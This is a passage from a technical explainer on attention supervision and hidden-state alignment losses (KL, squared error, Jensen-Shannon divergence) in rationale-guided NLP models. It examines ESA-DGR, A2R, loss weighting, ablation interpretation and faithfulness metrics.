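If raising the score of "thin" would reduce the task loss at a rate of 0.05, the word keeps 0.05 of the attention at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$, it would need ten times the benefit to the task to keep the same amount. (This concerns only the supervised weights; information from "thin" can still reach CLS through other positions.)

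The problem gets worse when the words are poorly marked. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies rationales made by matching words against a list instead of by people reading each text. In a review that begins "Painful to watch" but goes on to praise the acting, a list of strong sentiment words picks out "painful" and "riveting". Experts scored the importance of "riveting" at 0.9, "painful" at 0.1, and "but", which the list misses, at 0.7. Dividing the target equally among the marked words would give "painful" and "riveting" 0.5 each and "but" zero.

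Huang and colleagues proposed order loss for this situation. They applied it to gradient-based importance scores, but the formula also works for attention. It requires only that every marked word score at least as high as the highest-scoring unmarked word. With $k$ marked words out of $n$, checking every pair would take $k(n-k)$ comparisons, so they compare each marked word only with that unmarked word. They compare the scores by ratio because scores can vary by orders of magnitude. In the film-review example, the loss would be zero if the two marked words each had a weight of 0.26 and "thin" and "Harlow" each had 0.24. This would preserve attention to "thin", but the shortcut through "Harlow" would remain too.

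They also proposed a random gate, which switches the loss off more often as the marked words' total share grows. So once "riveting" has most of the weight, the loss does little more to raise the weight on "painful". Herrewijnen and colleagues report that DeBERTa, a later encoder similar to BERT, failed to converge with order loss.

The other losses send their gradients through the softmax differently. For squared error, the gradient on each score has the word's current attention as a factor:

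$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i} \sum_j (a_j - t_j)^2 = 2a_i \left[ (a_i - t_i) - \sum_j a_j (a_j - t_j) \right]$$

In the example this gives −0.18 for "superb" and −0.11 for "loved", so the marked word that already has more attention gains more. The KL divergence instead pushes hardest on "loved", because it is further from its target. A marked word with almost no attention gets a strong push from the KL divergence and hardly any from squared error. Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better. One possible reason is that it does less to force attention onto words the model has learned to ignore, some of which annotators may have marked unnecessarily.

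### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the formula above puts the target first. Reversing it gives

$$\text{KL}(a \,\|\, t) = \sum_j a_j \log \frac{a_j}{t_j}$$

The reversed loss divides by each word's target. Softmax attention weights are never exactly zero, so with equal-share targets this loss would be infinite for every text that has an unmarked word, whose target is zero. With the target first, unmarked words add nothing to the sum, because $t_j \log t_j$ counts as zero when $t_j$ is zero.

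The reversed version therefore needs a smoothed target, unless the target comes from a softmax, which is already smooth enough. In the 100-token text, mixing 90% of the equal-share target with 10% of a uniform one would give each marked word 0.091 and each unmarked word 0.001.

The direction also changes which mistakes the loss penalises most. With the target first, the loss mainly penalises missing a marked word. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one of the ten marked words, this loss grows without limit as the other nine weights approach zero, whereas the reversed loss levels off at about 2.4. The reversed loss mainly penalises attending to an unmarked word. It approaches 6.9 if the head puts nearly all its attention on one such word, and would be higher still with less smoothing. Putting the target first, as is usual, is therefore safer when annotators may have overlooked useful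 words.

### Setting lambda

The published values of $\lambda$ differ by a factor of more than 60,000:

| Source | Attention trained | Target | Loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong, Chen and colleagues | Single attention layer | Equal shares | KL divergence | 4 |
| Mathew and colleagues | CLS, last layer, up to 12 heads | Averaged marks, softmax with temperature | Cross-entropy | 100 |
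| Stacey and colleagues | CLS, last layer, 3 heads | Equal shares | Summed squared error | 1.0 (BERT), 0.8 (DeBERTa) |
| Jayaram and Allaway | All positions, layers and heads | Weighted marks | Mean squared error | 16,384 or 49,152 |
| Kamp and colleagues | Last layer | Mask itself | Binary cross-entropy | None (equivalent to 1) |

Much of this is due to the scale of the losses. In the earlier 100-token example, with equal-share targets and an untrained model that gives every token 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.30, the summed squared error is 0.09 and the mean squared error is 0.0009. Mean squared error would therefore need a $\lambda$ about 2,500 times larger than KL divergence to contribute as much to the total loss. Switching to a softmax target would shrink the KL divergence from 2.30 to 0.07. Jayaram and Allaway also average their loss over all training examples, only 3.9% of which have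 rationales in their full dataset. This makes the loss about 26 times smaller than if they averaged over only the examples with rationales.

Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the same effect on real data. For an untrained BERT on full film reviews, the KL divergence from their softmax target was 0.084 and the mean squared error was 0.0000008. They therefore divide the initial task loss by the initial attention loss and multiply the attention loss by the result, so that $\lambda = 1$ gives the two losses equal weight at the start of training. For BERT, this balancing factor ranged from 17 to 749 for KL divergence and from about 30,000 to over 54 million for mean squared error.

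The best $\lambda$ still varied after balancing. For BERT trained with KL divergence on film reviews, it was 7.56 with 100 training reviews, 1.01 with 200, 0.28 with 500 and 11.20 with all 1,472. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each search had only 20 trials and also tuned the learning rate.

There is also the question of what "best" means. Mathew, Stacey, Herrewijnen and their colleagues all chose $\lambda$ by classification performance on held-out data. That is reasonable for building a classifier, but the chosen value need not be the one that makes attention match the rationale most closely, let alone the one that makes the model rely on it most. (Whether the gains in accuracy come from the rationales at all is a separate question.)

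Ferreira and colleagues tried a way around this by setting a limit on the mismatch instead of a price for it. Training minimises the task loss subject to

$$L_{\text{alignment}} \le b$$

where $b$ is close to the lowest value the alignment loss reaches when a model trains on that loss alone. The usual technique, Lagrangian relaxation, turns $\lambda$ into a quantity that rises while the loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. The model then has to match the rationales closely, even if its classifications get worse.

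## How are hidden states aligned, and what does Jensen-Shannon divergence measure there?

Attention supervision controls how much weight a head gives each position but not the information held there, so some researchers also train the hidden states. A mask of ones and zeros converts easily into target attention weights, but no annotator can write down the right 512 numbers for the hidden state of "superb". Hidden-state alignment therefore compares a model's hidden states with others from the same model or from another model. For example, a developer might run our film review once in full and once with only the marked words, and add a loss for the difference between the two sets of hidden states.

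*Two-way Evidence self-Alignment based Dual-Gated Reasoning Enhancement* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar in a question-answering system called ESA-DGR. It measures the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares probability distributions. Hidden states aren't probability distributions, so this section first explains what JSD does with proper ones.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

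To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their average $M$, measure how far each is from $M$ in KL divergence, and average the two results:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Let $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$. Their average is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$, so

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.392 + 0 - 0.139 = 0.253$$

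$Q$ is $P$ in reverse order, so its divergence from $M$ is also 0.253 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The JSD is the average of the two divergences, so it is 0.253 nats as well. The direct KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is much larger, at 1.168 nats.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between $P$ and $Q$, then shows you only an outcome drawn from the chosen distribution. JSD is the average amount of information that the outcome gives you about the coin toss. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, it gives you none. If they have no outcomes in common, it tells you which distribution was chosen, and the JSD reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, which is one bit. The JSD in our example is 37% of that maximum.

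Swapping $P$ and $Q$ never changes the JSD. It leaves the KL divergence unchanged in this example only because the two distributions mirror each other. With $Q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ instead, the KL divergence is 0.594 in one direction and 0.277 in the other, while the JSD is 0.086 in both. The square root of the JSD is a true distance, as Nielsen notes in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025), so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

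Unlike KL divergence, JSD is always finite, as *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (2019) proves. The average $M$ is at least half of $P$, so $P/M$ never exceeds 2 and its logarithm never exceeds $\ln 2$.

This limit is useful when the two distributions being compared come from different input text. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) describes training a student model, which is given only a question, to imitate a teacher that is also given a hint. The hint can make the teacher so confident that it assigns almost no probability to words the student still rates as plausible, and a KL divergence from student to teacher then penalizes each of those words heavily. JSD caps the penalty, so the student can learn from the teacher without having to reproduce a distribution that depends on a hint it doesn't have.

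### Weak gradients when distributions barely overlap

A loss with a ceiling has to flatten out as it approaches the ceiling, and a flat loss gives training very little to work with. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) derives the gradient for a fixed $P$, with a weight of $w_i = \frac{1}{2}\ln(q_i/m_i)$ for each outcome. If $Q$ is a softmax of scores $z_i$, this becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{JSD}}{\partial z_i} = q_i \Big( w_i - \sum_j q_j w_j \Big)$$

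The KL divergence with $P$ as the target has the simpler gradient $q_i - p_i$, as in the attention losses. The two behave very differently as the overlap shrinks:

| $P$ | $Q$ | JSD | Largest JSD gradient | Largest KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.253 | 0.107 | 0.600 |
| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) | 0.685 | 0.004 | 0.997 |

In the lower row, $Q$ is almost as wrong as it can be, yet the JSD gradient is 28 times smaller than in the upper row. This follows from the formula. Almost all of $Q$'s probability is on the last outcome, so that outcome's weight is close to the average weight and the difference in the brackets is almost zero. The difference is large for the outcome that $Q$ should move towards, but the formula multiplies it by that outcome's probability, which is only 0.001.

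*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that, for any small number $\epsilon$, some distributions within $\epsilon$ of complete separation have a JSD gradient below $\epsilon$. The proof also covers the reversed KL divergence. However, *OmniOPSD* (2026) shows that for softmax distributions the gradient is exactly zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The gradient is exactly zero in the best-known case of the problem, which involves image generators. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied generators whose images occupy a thin slice of the space of possible images, as real photographs do. Two such slices typically have almost no overlap, so the JSD is $\ln 2$ however close together they lie, and gradient descent has no indication of which way to move. In a one-dimensional version, one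 distribution has all its probability at 0 and the other has all of it at $\theta$. Their JSD is 0.693 at both $\theta = 5$ and $\theta = 0.001$, and drops to zero only at $\theta = 0$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the problem to the mismatch between JSD and this kind of geometry, and considers JSD itself a valid measure. Softmax outputs always overlap a little, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to language models, but a model that starts far from its target can still learn very slowly.

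JSD also has a smaller gradient than KL divergence when two distributions almost agree, a quarter of the size according to *ShortOPD* (2026). This is harmless in itself, but replacing KL divergence with JSD while keeping the same $\lambda$ weakens the alignment.

### Turning a vector into probabilities

JSD compares probability distributions, whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, but the entries of a hidden state can be negative and sum to anything. Zhang and colleagues write $\text{JS}(Z_R \| Z_U)$ for two sets of hidden states but never explain how they turn these into distributions. Their loss also includes a KL divergence between hidden states, and they don't explain the conversion there either. Reproducing the method would require looking for the conversion in their code, which they posted to an anonymous repository.

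The obvious candidate is a softmax over the entries of each vector, as though every dimension were a possible outcome. It throws some information away. The vector $(2, 1, 0)$ becomes $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$, and so does $(5, 4, 3)$, because adding a constant $c$ to every entry multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{h_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{h_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{h_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{h_j}} = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

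The JSD between these vectors is therefore zero, although the ordinary distance between them is 5.2. By itself this isn't a serious problem, because it affects only one direction out of hundreds or thousands. Layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean from a vector's entries, also often removes the same information. ESA-DGR normalises its hidden states in this way, so losing that information may hardly matter there.

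I would worry more about the exponential.

After a softmax, the vectors $(0, 1, -1)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$ have a JSD of 0.248. Raising the first entry of both from 0 to 10 leaves the difference between the vectors unchanged, but the JSD falls to 0.00005 because the large shared entry takes nearly all the probability. If a few dimensions are much larger than the rest, a loss of this kind mostly compares those few. The JSD also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the hidden states together would change it, even though every distance and angle between them would stay the same and the next layer's weights could compensate for the rotation.

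Other methods avoid some of these problems. A developer can pass each hidden state through the model's output layer, which gives real probabilities for the next token, but the comparison then misses anything the output layer ignores. The loss can also work without probabilities. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes aligning a model's correct answers to the same problem by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The loss applies to the last layer at the token just before the model writes its final answer. Similarity there is higher than during the reasoning (about 0.4) but lower than within the answer (above 0.9), where a loss would have little left to improve.

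### How ESA-DGR works

ESA-DGR answers questions that require facts from several documents. One example question in the paper is when the car that Garrett Smithley drives for MBM Motorsports went on sale. The model first issues a "claim", in effect a search query, to identify the car. The retrieved text mentions Smithley's Toyota Camry, but also the MBM Tourismo, a very rare car unrelated to Smithley. The system should use the sentence about the Camry and ignore the Tourismo.

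**The token mask.** A selector gives each token of the retrieved evidence a value $m_j$, where 1 keeps the token and 0 removes it. A plain yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues sample the values from a "hard Kumaraswamy" distribution. This kind of sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range a little and clips whatever falls outside. If the stretched range is −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of 0.05 becomes 0, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1, and 0.5 stays where it is. Many values land on exactly 0 or 1, while gradients can pass through the rest. A penalty keeps the selection short and continuous:

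$$L_s = \lambda_1 \sum_j |m_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j |m_j - m_{j-1}|$$

The masks 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 both keep three tokens, but the first switches between 0 and 1 twice and the second five times, so the penalty is lower for the unbroken phrase.

Two attention modules sit on top of the language model's last layer. One processes the full evidence and the other processes the selected evidence. Each passes its result through a small feed-forward network, which outputs a set of hidden states, $Z_R$ for the full evidence and $Z_U$ for the selected evidence. Zhang and colleagues call reasoning from the selected evidence "strict".

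**Aligning attention and mask.** A cross-entropy loss compares the mask with the attention weights of the full-evidence module. The attention, initially that of the original language model, guides the mask, which is the reverse of attention supervision. The loss uses no human rationales. Zhang and colleagues want this guidance to stop the selector from choosing tokens by position or surface pattern, but the mask also inherits the faults of the attention. If the model attends to the Tourismo because "MBM" appears in the question, the selector will learn to keep the Tourismo.

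Training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between $Z_R$ and $Z_U$, which pulls the two sets of hidden states together. Zhang and colleagues expect this to help $Z_U$ make better use of the selected words and $Z_R$ concentrate on the causal information in the full text. They chose JSD because they want the two sets to move towards each other. JSD is symmetric, but both sets move only if both receive gradients. *OmniOPSD* also trains with a form of JSD, but it blocks the gradient on the teacher's side, so only the student moves.

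The complete alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lambda_3\, \text{CE}(\alpha_R, m) + \lambda_4\, \text{JSD}(Z_R, Z_U) + \lambda_5\, L_s$$

where $\alpha_R$ is the full-evidence attention and CE the cross-entropy. Training adjusts $\lambda_5$ as it goes, by the same Lagrangian technique that Ferreira and colleagues used for attention.

**The two gates.** The selection may have left out something important, so the system doesn't rely on it alone. A gate, which is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, mixes the selected-evidence states with the full-evidence states. Another gate mixes the result with $Z$, the last-layer states of the original language model:

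$$Z' = g_1 \odot Z_U + (1 - g_1) \odot Z_R, \qquad Z_{\text{final}} = g_2 \odot Z' + (1 - g_2) \odot Z$$

Suppose one dimension is 1.0 in $Z_U$, 0.4 in $Z_R$ and −0.2 in $Z$. With $g_1 = 0.75$ and $g_2 = 0.9$, the mixture $Z'$ is 0.85 and the final value is 0.745. The original states are meant to supply general knowledge, so that the model doesn't keep doubting facts such as the paper's example, that Washington is the capital of the United States.

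The gates probably make the answers more robust, but they weaken the mask as an explanation. Words that the selector removed can still affect the answer through $Z_R$ and $Z$, so a reader who sees only the selected sentence can't conclude that the answer came from it. The first gate is also useful only if $Z_U$ and $Z_R$ differ, since otherwise every value of $g_1$ gives the same result, but the JSD loss trains them to be the same.

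### Training in phases

The rest of the training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a reward function scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as raising the probability of the correct answer, but the reward function they print checks only the form of a response, not whether its answer is correct. It checks that the response has all the required tags, has them in the right order, and doesn't give both a new search claim and a final answer.

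Zhang and colleagues report two problems with training everything at once. The JSD is meaningless until the selector picks reasonable tokens, because until then it would pull the full-evidence states towards states built from the wrong words. The gradients of the alignment losses also conflict with those of the GRPO objective, which made training unstable and performance worse. Gradients conflict when they push the same parameter in opposite directions. If one loss would raise a weight by 0.4 and the other would lower it by 0.5, the weight moves by only −0.1, and the first loss gets worse.

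Each epoch therefore has two phases. In the first, the selector trains on the cross-entropy and the mask penalty. In the second, a switch in the loss turns on the GRPO objective together with the JSD and a KL divergence between $Z_{\text{final}}$ and $Z'$, which keeps the final states close to those based on the evidence. The cross-entropy and the mask penalty contribute no gradients in this second phase. The two phases repeat until the GRPO loss converges.

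This schedule separates only part of the alignment loss from GRPO. The model still trains on the JSD and the reward at the same time, so the two can still conflict. Zhang and colleagues list better handling of gradient conflicts as future work.

### Aligning outputs, and matching a fixed teacher

JSD is better justified when it compares a model's outputs, which are already probabilities. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) uses it this way in a system called A2R, short for "attention-to-rationale". A2R addresses a problem with models in which a selector picks a rationale and a predictor classifies the text from that rationale alone. The predictor learns only from what the selector picks. If the selector starts with a poor sentence, the predictor becomes good at using that sentence and bad at using any other, so training doesn't push the selector towards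 a better one.

The paper illustrates this "interlocking" with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The loss is 1 if the selector and predictor both use the first sentence, and 2 if both use the second. Once both use the second, they stay there, because switching only the selector raises the loss to 10 and switching only the predictor raises it to 20.

A2R adds another predictor, which reads the whole text weighted by soft attention. The selector uses the same attention weights as probabilities for choosing the rationale. Each predictor has its own classification loss, and a JSD term pulls their predictions together. If the rationale-based predictor gives our film review a 0.6 probability of being positive and the attention-based predictor gives it 0.9, the JSD is 0.063. The selector learns from the attention-based predictor and the JSD, but receives no gradient from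 the rationale-based predictor's classification loss. The paper's reason for using JSD is that its scale and gradients are similar to those of the other losses. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 worked, as did values from about 0.1 to 2.

To provoke interlocking, the experiments first trained the predictor for 20 epochs on only the first sentence of each beer review, which rarely concerns aroma. When rating aroma, an ordinary selector then chose the first sentence for 80.5% of test reviews, and its overlap with human rationales was only 11.0 (F1, out of 100). A2R chose it for 41.5% and scored 46.3. When rating palate, both systems failed, choosing the first sentence at least 97% of the time. On film reviews, without this deliberately skewed training, A2R raised the overlap from 24.1 to 34.9. These scores measure plausibility. A2R's more important design choice for faithfulness is to discard the attention-based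 predictor after training, so that the final predictor receives only the selected words, whereas ESA-DGR keeps all the routes through which other text can affect its prediction.

Two predictors can reach the same label by different means, so matching outputs is a looser requirement than matching hidden states. Distillation, in which a smaller or more efficient student model learns from a teacher, often matches both. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes how to match hidden states when the two models split text into tokens differently. The method pairs up corresponding positions and layers, then uses a learned projection to convert the student's vectors to the teacher's dimensions before comparing them. This gives the student much more information per position than matching a few probabilities, and it helped most in some cases where both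 models had the same architecture. The teacher's states stay fixed throughout, which rules out the failure described next.

### How two-way alignment can collapse

The easiest way to align two sets of hidden states is to make them all identical. If the full-evidence and selected-evidence modules output the same constant vector for every question, their JSD is zero, its lowest possible value, but the vector contains no information about the question or the evidence. The gradient is also zero wherever the two distributions are equal, so the alignment loss would not undo this collapse, and something else has to keep the states informative.

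A model can't match a fixed teacher by producing the same hidden state for every text, because the teacher's states differ from text to text. In A2R, each predictor also has to classify the text correctly, which discourages constant outputs. Two predictors that always answered "50% positive" would agree perfectly, but each would have a classification loss of 0.693.

Whether the task loss is strong enough to prevent collapse depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a film-review classifier gives correct labels a probability of 0.9, for a task loss of 0.105, and its two sets of states have a JSD of 0.25. Collapse would raise the task loss to 0.693 and reduce the JSD to zero, so it would lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 2.35. Because JSD has a maximum, collapse could not lower this classifier's total loss at any $\lambda$ below 0.85, however different the states were. An unbounded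 alignment loss gives no such guarantee.

Partial collapse is harder to prevent. Suppose 2% of questions depend on a detail outside the selected evidence, and losing it would raise the task loss on those questions by 0.5. The average task loss would rise by only 0.01. If dropping the detail from the full-evidence states reduced the JSD by 0.02, training at $\lambda = 1$ would drop it. The alignment is meant to discard irrelevant text, but the JSD does not distinguish irrelevant text from evidence that the selector missed.

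ESA-DGR's task objective depends only on $Z_{\text{final}}$, so $Z_R$ and $Z_U$ could collapse if the second gate let the original model's states through and the model answered from those. The KL divergence between $Z_{\text{final}}$ and $Z'$ discourages this, because a constant $Z'$ would match informative final states poorly. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss collapse or mention blocking gradients on either side of the JSD. The accuracy gains they report make a complete collapse unlikely, and in one example they plot, the tokens inside and outside the rationale form separate groups, which constant states could not do. A more direct test would compare the hidden states for many unrelated questions, since these would be nearly identical after a collapse.

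A low JSD can't replace such a test, because two distributions can also match when both favour bad behaviour. *ShortOPD* reports that in one case of distillation, student models got stuck repeating the same text. Given that repetitive text, the teacher also assigned a high probability to continuing the loop. The JSD between teacher and students was therefore low, and the loss did little to correct the students.

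## What do ablations of token and hidden-state alignment show?

An *ablation* retrains a system without one of its components to see what that component contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The full ESA-DGR system matched the reference answer exactly on 36.8% of questions, compared with 31.3% for the best competing system, the search agent Search-o1.

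The table also gives F1, which awards partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "Toyota Camry", the answer "Camry" scores 0 on exact match and 67 on F1.

| Version | Exact match | F1 | Change in exact match | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ESA-DGR | 36.8 | 47.3 | | |
| No token alignment (cross-entropy) | 32.1 | 45.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| No hidden-state alignment (JSD) | 28.2 | 35.2 | −8.6 | −12.1 |
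| No first gate | 33.8 | 44.2 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| No second gate | 32.9 | 42.5 | −3.9 | −4.8 |
| One gate instead of two | 34.5 | 41.8 | −2.3 | −5.5 |
| Supervised training instead of GRPO | 33.2 | 43.5 | −3.6 | −3.8 |
| SEER-style extraction instead of the selector and gates | 35.0 | 45.6 | −1.8 | −1.7 |

Removing the JSD hurts performance by far the most, although Zhang and colleagues single out the two-gate design in their comments. The gap between F1 and exact match, which reflects partial credit, is 10.5 points for the full system, 13.7 without token alignment and 7.0 without the JSD. So removing token alignment turned many answers into near misses, while removing the JSD made more of them simply wrong.

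The last row is the strange one. It replaces the selector and both gates with extraction in the style of SEER, an earlier system, and keeps the GRPO training. The alignment losses go too, since they have nothing left to align. Taking out all of this costs 1.8 points, yet taking out the JSD alone costs 8.6. The JSD can't be worth 8.6 points in any general sense if the whole package that contains it is worth 1.8. (SEER without GRPO scored 27.5, so most of ESA-DGR's lead over SEER appears once SEER gets the same reinforcement learning.)

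### Why removing one loss can hurt more than replacing the modules

The two rows come from different kinds of test, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls leave-one-out (the first row) and a component swap (the second). Leave-one-out measures how badly a system does when one part is missing and everything designed around it stays. A swap measures what a developer gains by choosing one design over another.

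ESA-DGR's first gate was very likely designed to work with the JSD. It mixes the full-evidence and selected-evidence states one dimension at a time, which makes sense only if each dimension means the same thing in both. Suppose "the car is a Toyota" is encoded as +1 in some dimension of one set and −1 in the same dimension of the other. An equal mixture is 0, which loses the fact. If alignment has made both values +1, the mixture is also +1. Without the JSD, the gate may therefore be scrambling information that is intact in each set.

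The scores fit this explanation, since mixing unaligned states gave 28.2, below the 33.8 for the version without the first gate. But the gate is learned, so it could in principle have avoided the problem by ignoring one of the two sets, and it isn't clear from the scores why it didn't. Testing a version with neither the first gate nor the JSD would help. A score of about 34 would mean that the JSD is mainly useful for making the gate work, while a drop to about 28 would mean that alignment has some value of its own.

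The same kind of confusion arises outside ESA-DGR. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) lists several known limits of removing components. Other parts may compensate, which makes the missing part look less important than it is, and the result depends on what researchers put in its place. The paper adds a case in which removing a component also cuts a path that other parts share, so both losses are attributed to that component. In that case, removal and retraining produced results that differed by roughly a factor of ten.

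Zhang and colleagues varied each loss weight separately and describe performance as stable, with the best results at about 0.5 or 1.0. Removing the JSD is the same as setting its weight to zero, so if performance is stable across the weights they tried, the score must fall steeply somewhere between zero and the smallest of them. A broken dependency would produce this pattern, because a little alignment may be enough to make the states compatible, and more would then add nothing. The hidden-state loss in *Right Makes Might* was more sensitive to its weight. At five times the best weight, accuracy fell below that of the system without the loss, and at ten times, training diverged.

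Another possible explanation is that the run without the JSD just went badly. Zhang and colleagues give no spread over random seeds, and they report that training the losses together was unstable before they split it into phases. On 500 test questions, a score near 36% has a standard error of about 2.1 points from the choice of questions alone; on 5,000 it would be 0.7. The 8.6-point drop is too large to come from the choice of questions, but a single bad training run could still cause it. The 1.8-point gap in the last row could easily be noise.

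At least one number in the table is also wrong. For the version without the first gate, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 45.2 (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference), a recall of 42.7 (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer) and a mean F1 of 44.2. An answer's F1 is never higher than the average of its precision and recall, so the mean F1 can't be higher than 43.95, or 44.0 allowing for rounding. The error is small, but several of the differences the ablation relies on are small too.

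The ablation suggests only that ESA-DGR, as built, needs the JSD to score well on this dataset with this model. Whether the JSD would help a system with no gates is unknown.

### What the scores measure

Exact match and F1 compare the answer with a reference, so a model that remembered the answer from its original training would get full marks without reading the documents. ESA-DGR may have answered some questions this way. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.2% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents, about half of ESA-DGR's score, and ESA-DGR's second gate is meant to let such remembered knowledge in.

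Precision and recall also cannot show whether an answer depended on the evidence, because both are counts of words shared with the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues list them under answer quality but call them "reasoning faithfulness" in the caption of their loss-weight plots.

Their separate evidence score seems more relevant. It follows the protocol in *SEER* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which combines three scores for a piece of extracted text.

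The *faithfulness* score uses AlignScore, a model that estimates how far one text follows from another, to compare the extracted text with the retrieved passage. It therefore detects made-up evidence, which is a different sense of "faithful" from the one used so far. For the question about Garrett Smithley's car, SEER extracted the sentence about the rare MBM Tourismo. That sentence should score close to 1 because it comes from the retrieved text, even though it doesn't help answer the question.

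The *helpfulness* score asks whether the extracted text makes the correct answer more probable. If $p_0$ is the probability of the correct answer given only the question, and $p_1$ its probability once the evidence is added, the score is

$$s^h = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_1}{p_0}\right) = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

Evidence that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.75, and evidence that changes nothing scores 0.5. These probabilities come from another language model, Flan-T5-XL, so the score measures whether the evidence would help that model. It is a poor measure of whether ESA-DGR used the evidence.

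The *conciseness* score is the similarity between the extracted text and a one-sentence answer that GPT-3.5 writes from the question and the correct answer. Without it, an extractor could do well on the other two scores by returning the whole passage.

Zhao and colleagues then take a weighted average of the three scores, giving more weight to whichever varies most relative to its mean. None of the three uses the tested system's answer, so anyone could compute ESA-DGR's evidence score with its answering half switched off. ESA-DGR scores higher than SEER, which is decent evidence that its selector picks better text (for Smithley's car, it picked the sentence about the Toyota Camry). But the ablation table has no evidence scores, so it doesn't show whether either alignment loss improves selection.

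Related work has a similar gap between the terms it uses and what it measures. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) probes hidden states for conflicts between a model's knowledge and the supplied text, adjusts attention accordingly, and reports gains in accuracy and "contextual faithfulness". An answer that agrees with the text is useful, but it doesn't show that the model used the text, because a model that already knew the answer would agree with it too.

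### A mismatched target

One missing run would pull the full-evidence states towards selected-evidence states from a different question. If the score stayed near 36.8, the JSD would be working as a general stabiliser, and it wouldn't matter which evidence it aligned to. If the score fell to 28 or below, the match with the right evidence would matter. (Studies of attention supervision use random tokens for the same purpose.)

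*Right Makes Might* includes a control of this type, although its loss aligns correct solutions with each other, not with evidence. Over four competition benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 49.7% with the alignment loss. When the loss aligned all solutions, including wrong ones, the average was 42.6%. Most of the gain therefore depended on aligning only correct solutions, not on similarity itself.

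Another result from the same ablation is harder to interpret. A loss that pushed all solutions *apart*, roughly the opposite of the method, scored 45.3%, a gain of more than three points. Each benchmark has only 30 to 45 questions, the scores are for each version's best checkpoint, and the results include no spread over seeds, so differences of three points probably mean little. The eight-point gain is harder to dismiss, but it is only a gain in accuracy.

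### Deleting the evidence

The other missing experiment would test faithfulness directly by deleting the selected sentences from the input and asking the question again. The sentences have to be deleted from the text itself, because words that ESA-DGR's mask removes can still affect the answer by other routes. If the JSD makes the model rely more on the evidence, deletion should change more answers in the model trained with the JSD than in the one trained without it.

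Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, ran this test on fact-checking models. Such a model reads a claim and a document, decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim, and cites the sentences it used. They delete the cited sentences and ask again. A model that relied on them should switch to "not enough information". Their main measure, immediate sensitivity, is

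$$\text{IS} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is accuracy on the original verdict before the deletion and $a_1$ is accuracy on that same verdict afterwards.

On FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning was 96.2% accurate and had a sensitivity of 10.75%. It therefore still gave the original verdict for about 86% of claims after the sentences it had cited were removed. Deng and colleagues then trained a version with additional documents that lacked the supporting sentences, for which the correct response was "not enough information". Its sensitivity was 99.1%, while its accuracy was nearly unchanged at 95.7%.

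The comparison slightly favors the second model, which trained on almost exactly what the test checks. Some of the first model's persistence may also be legitimate, since other sentences in an article can support the same verdict. All runs used one fixed seed. On claims about climate, which neither model had trained on, the second model was less accurate (74.9% against 84.5%). Still, these results make it hard to infer anything about reliance on evidence from an exact-match score.

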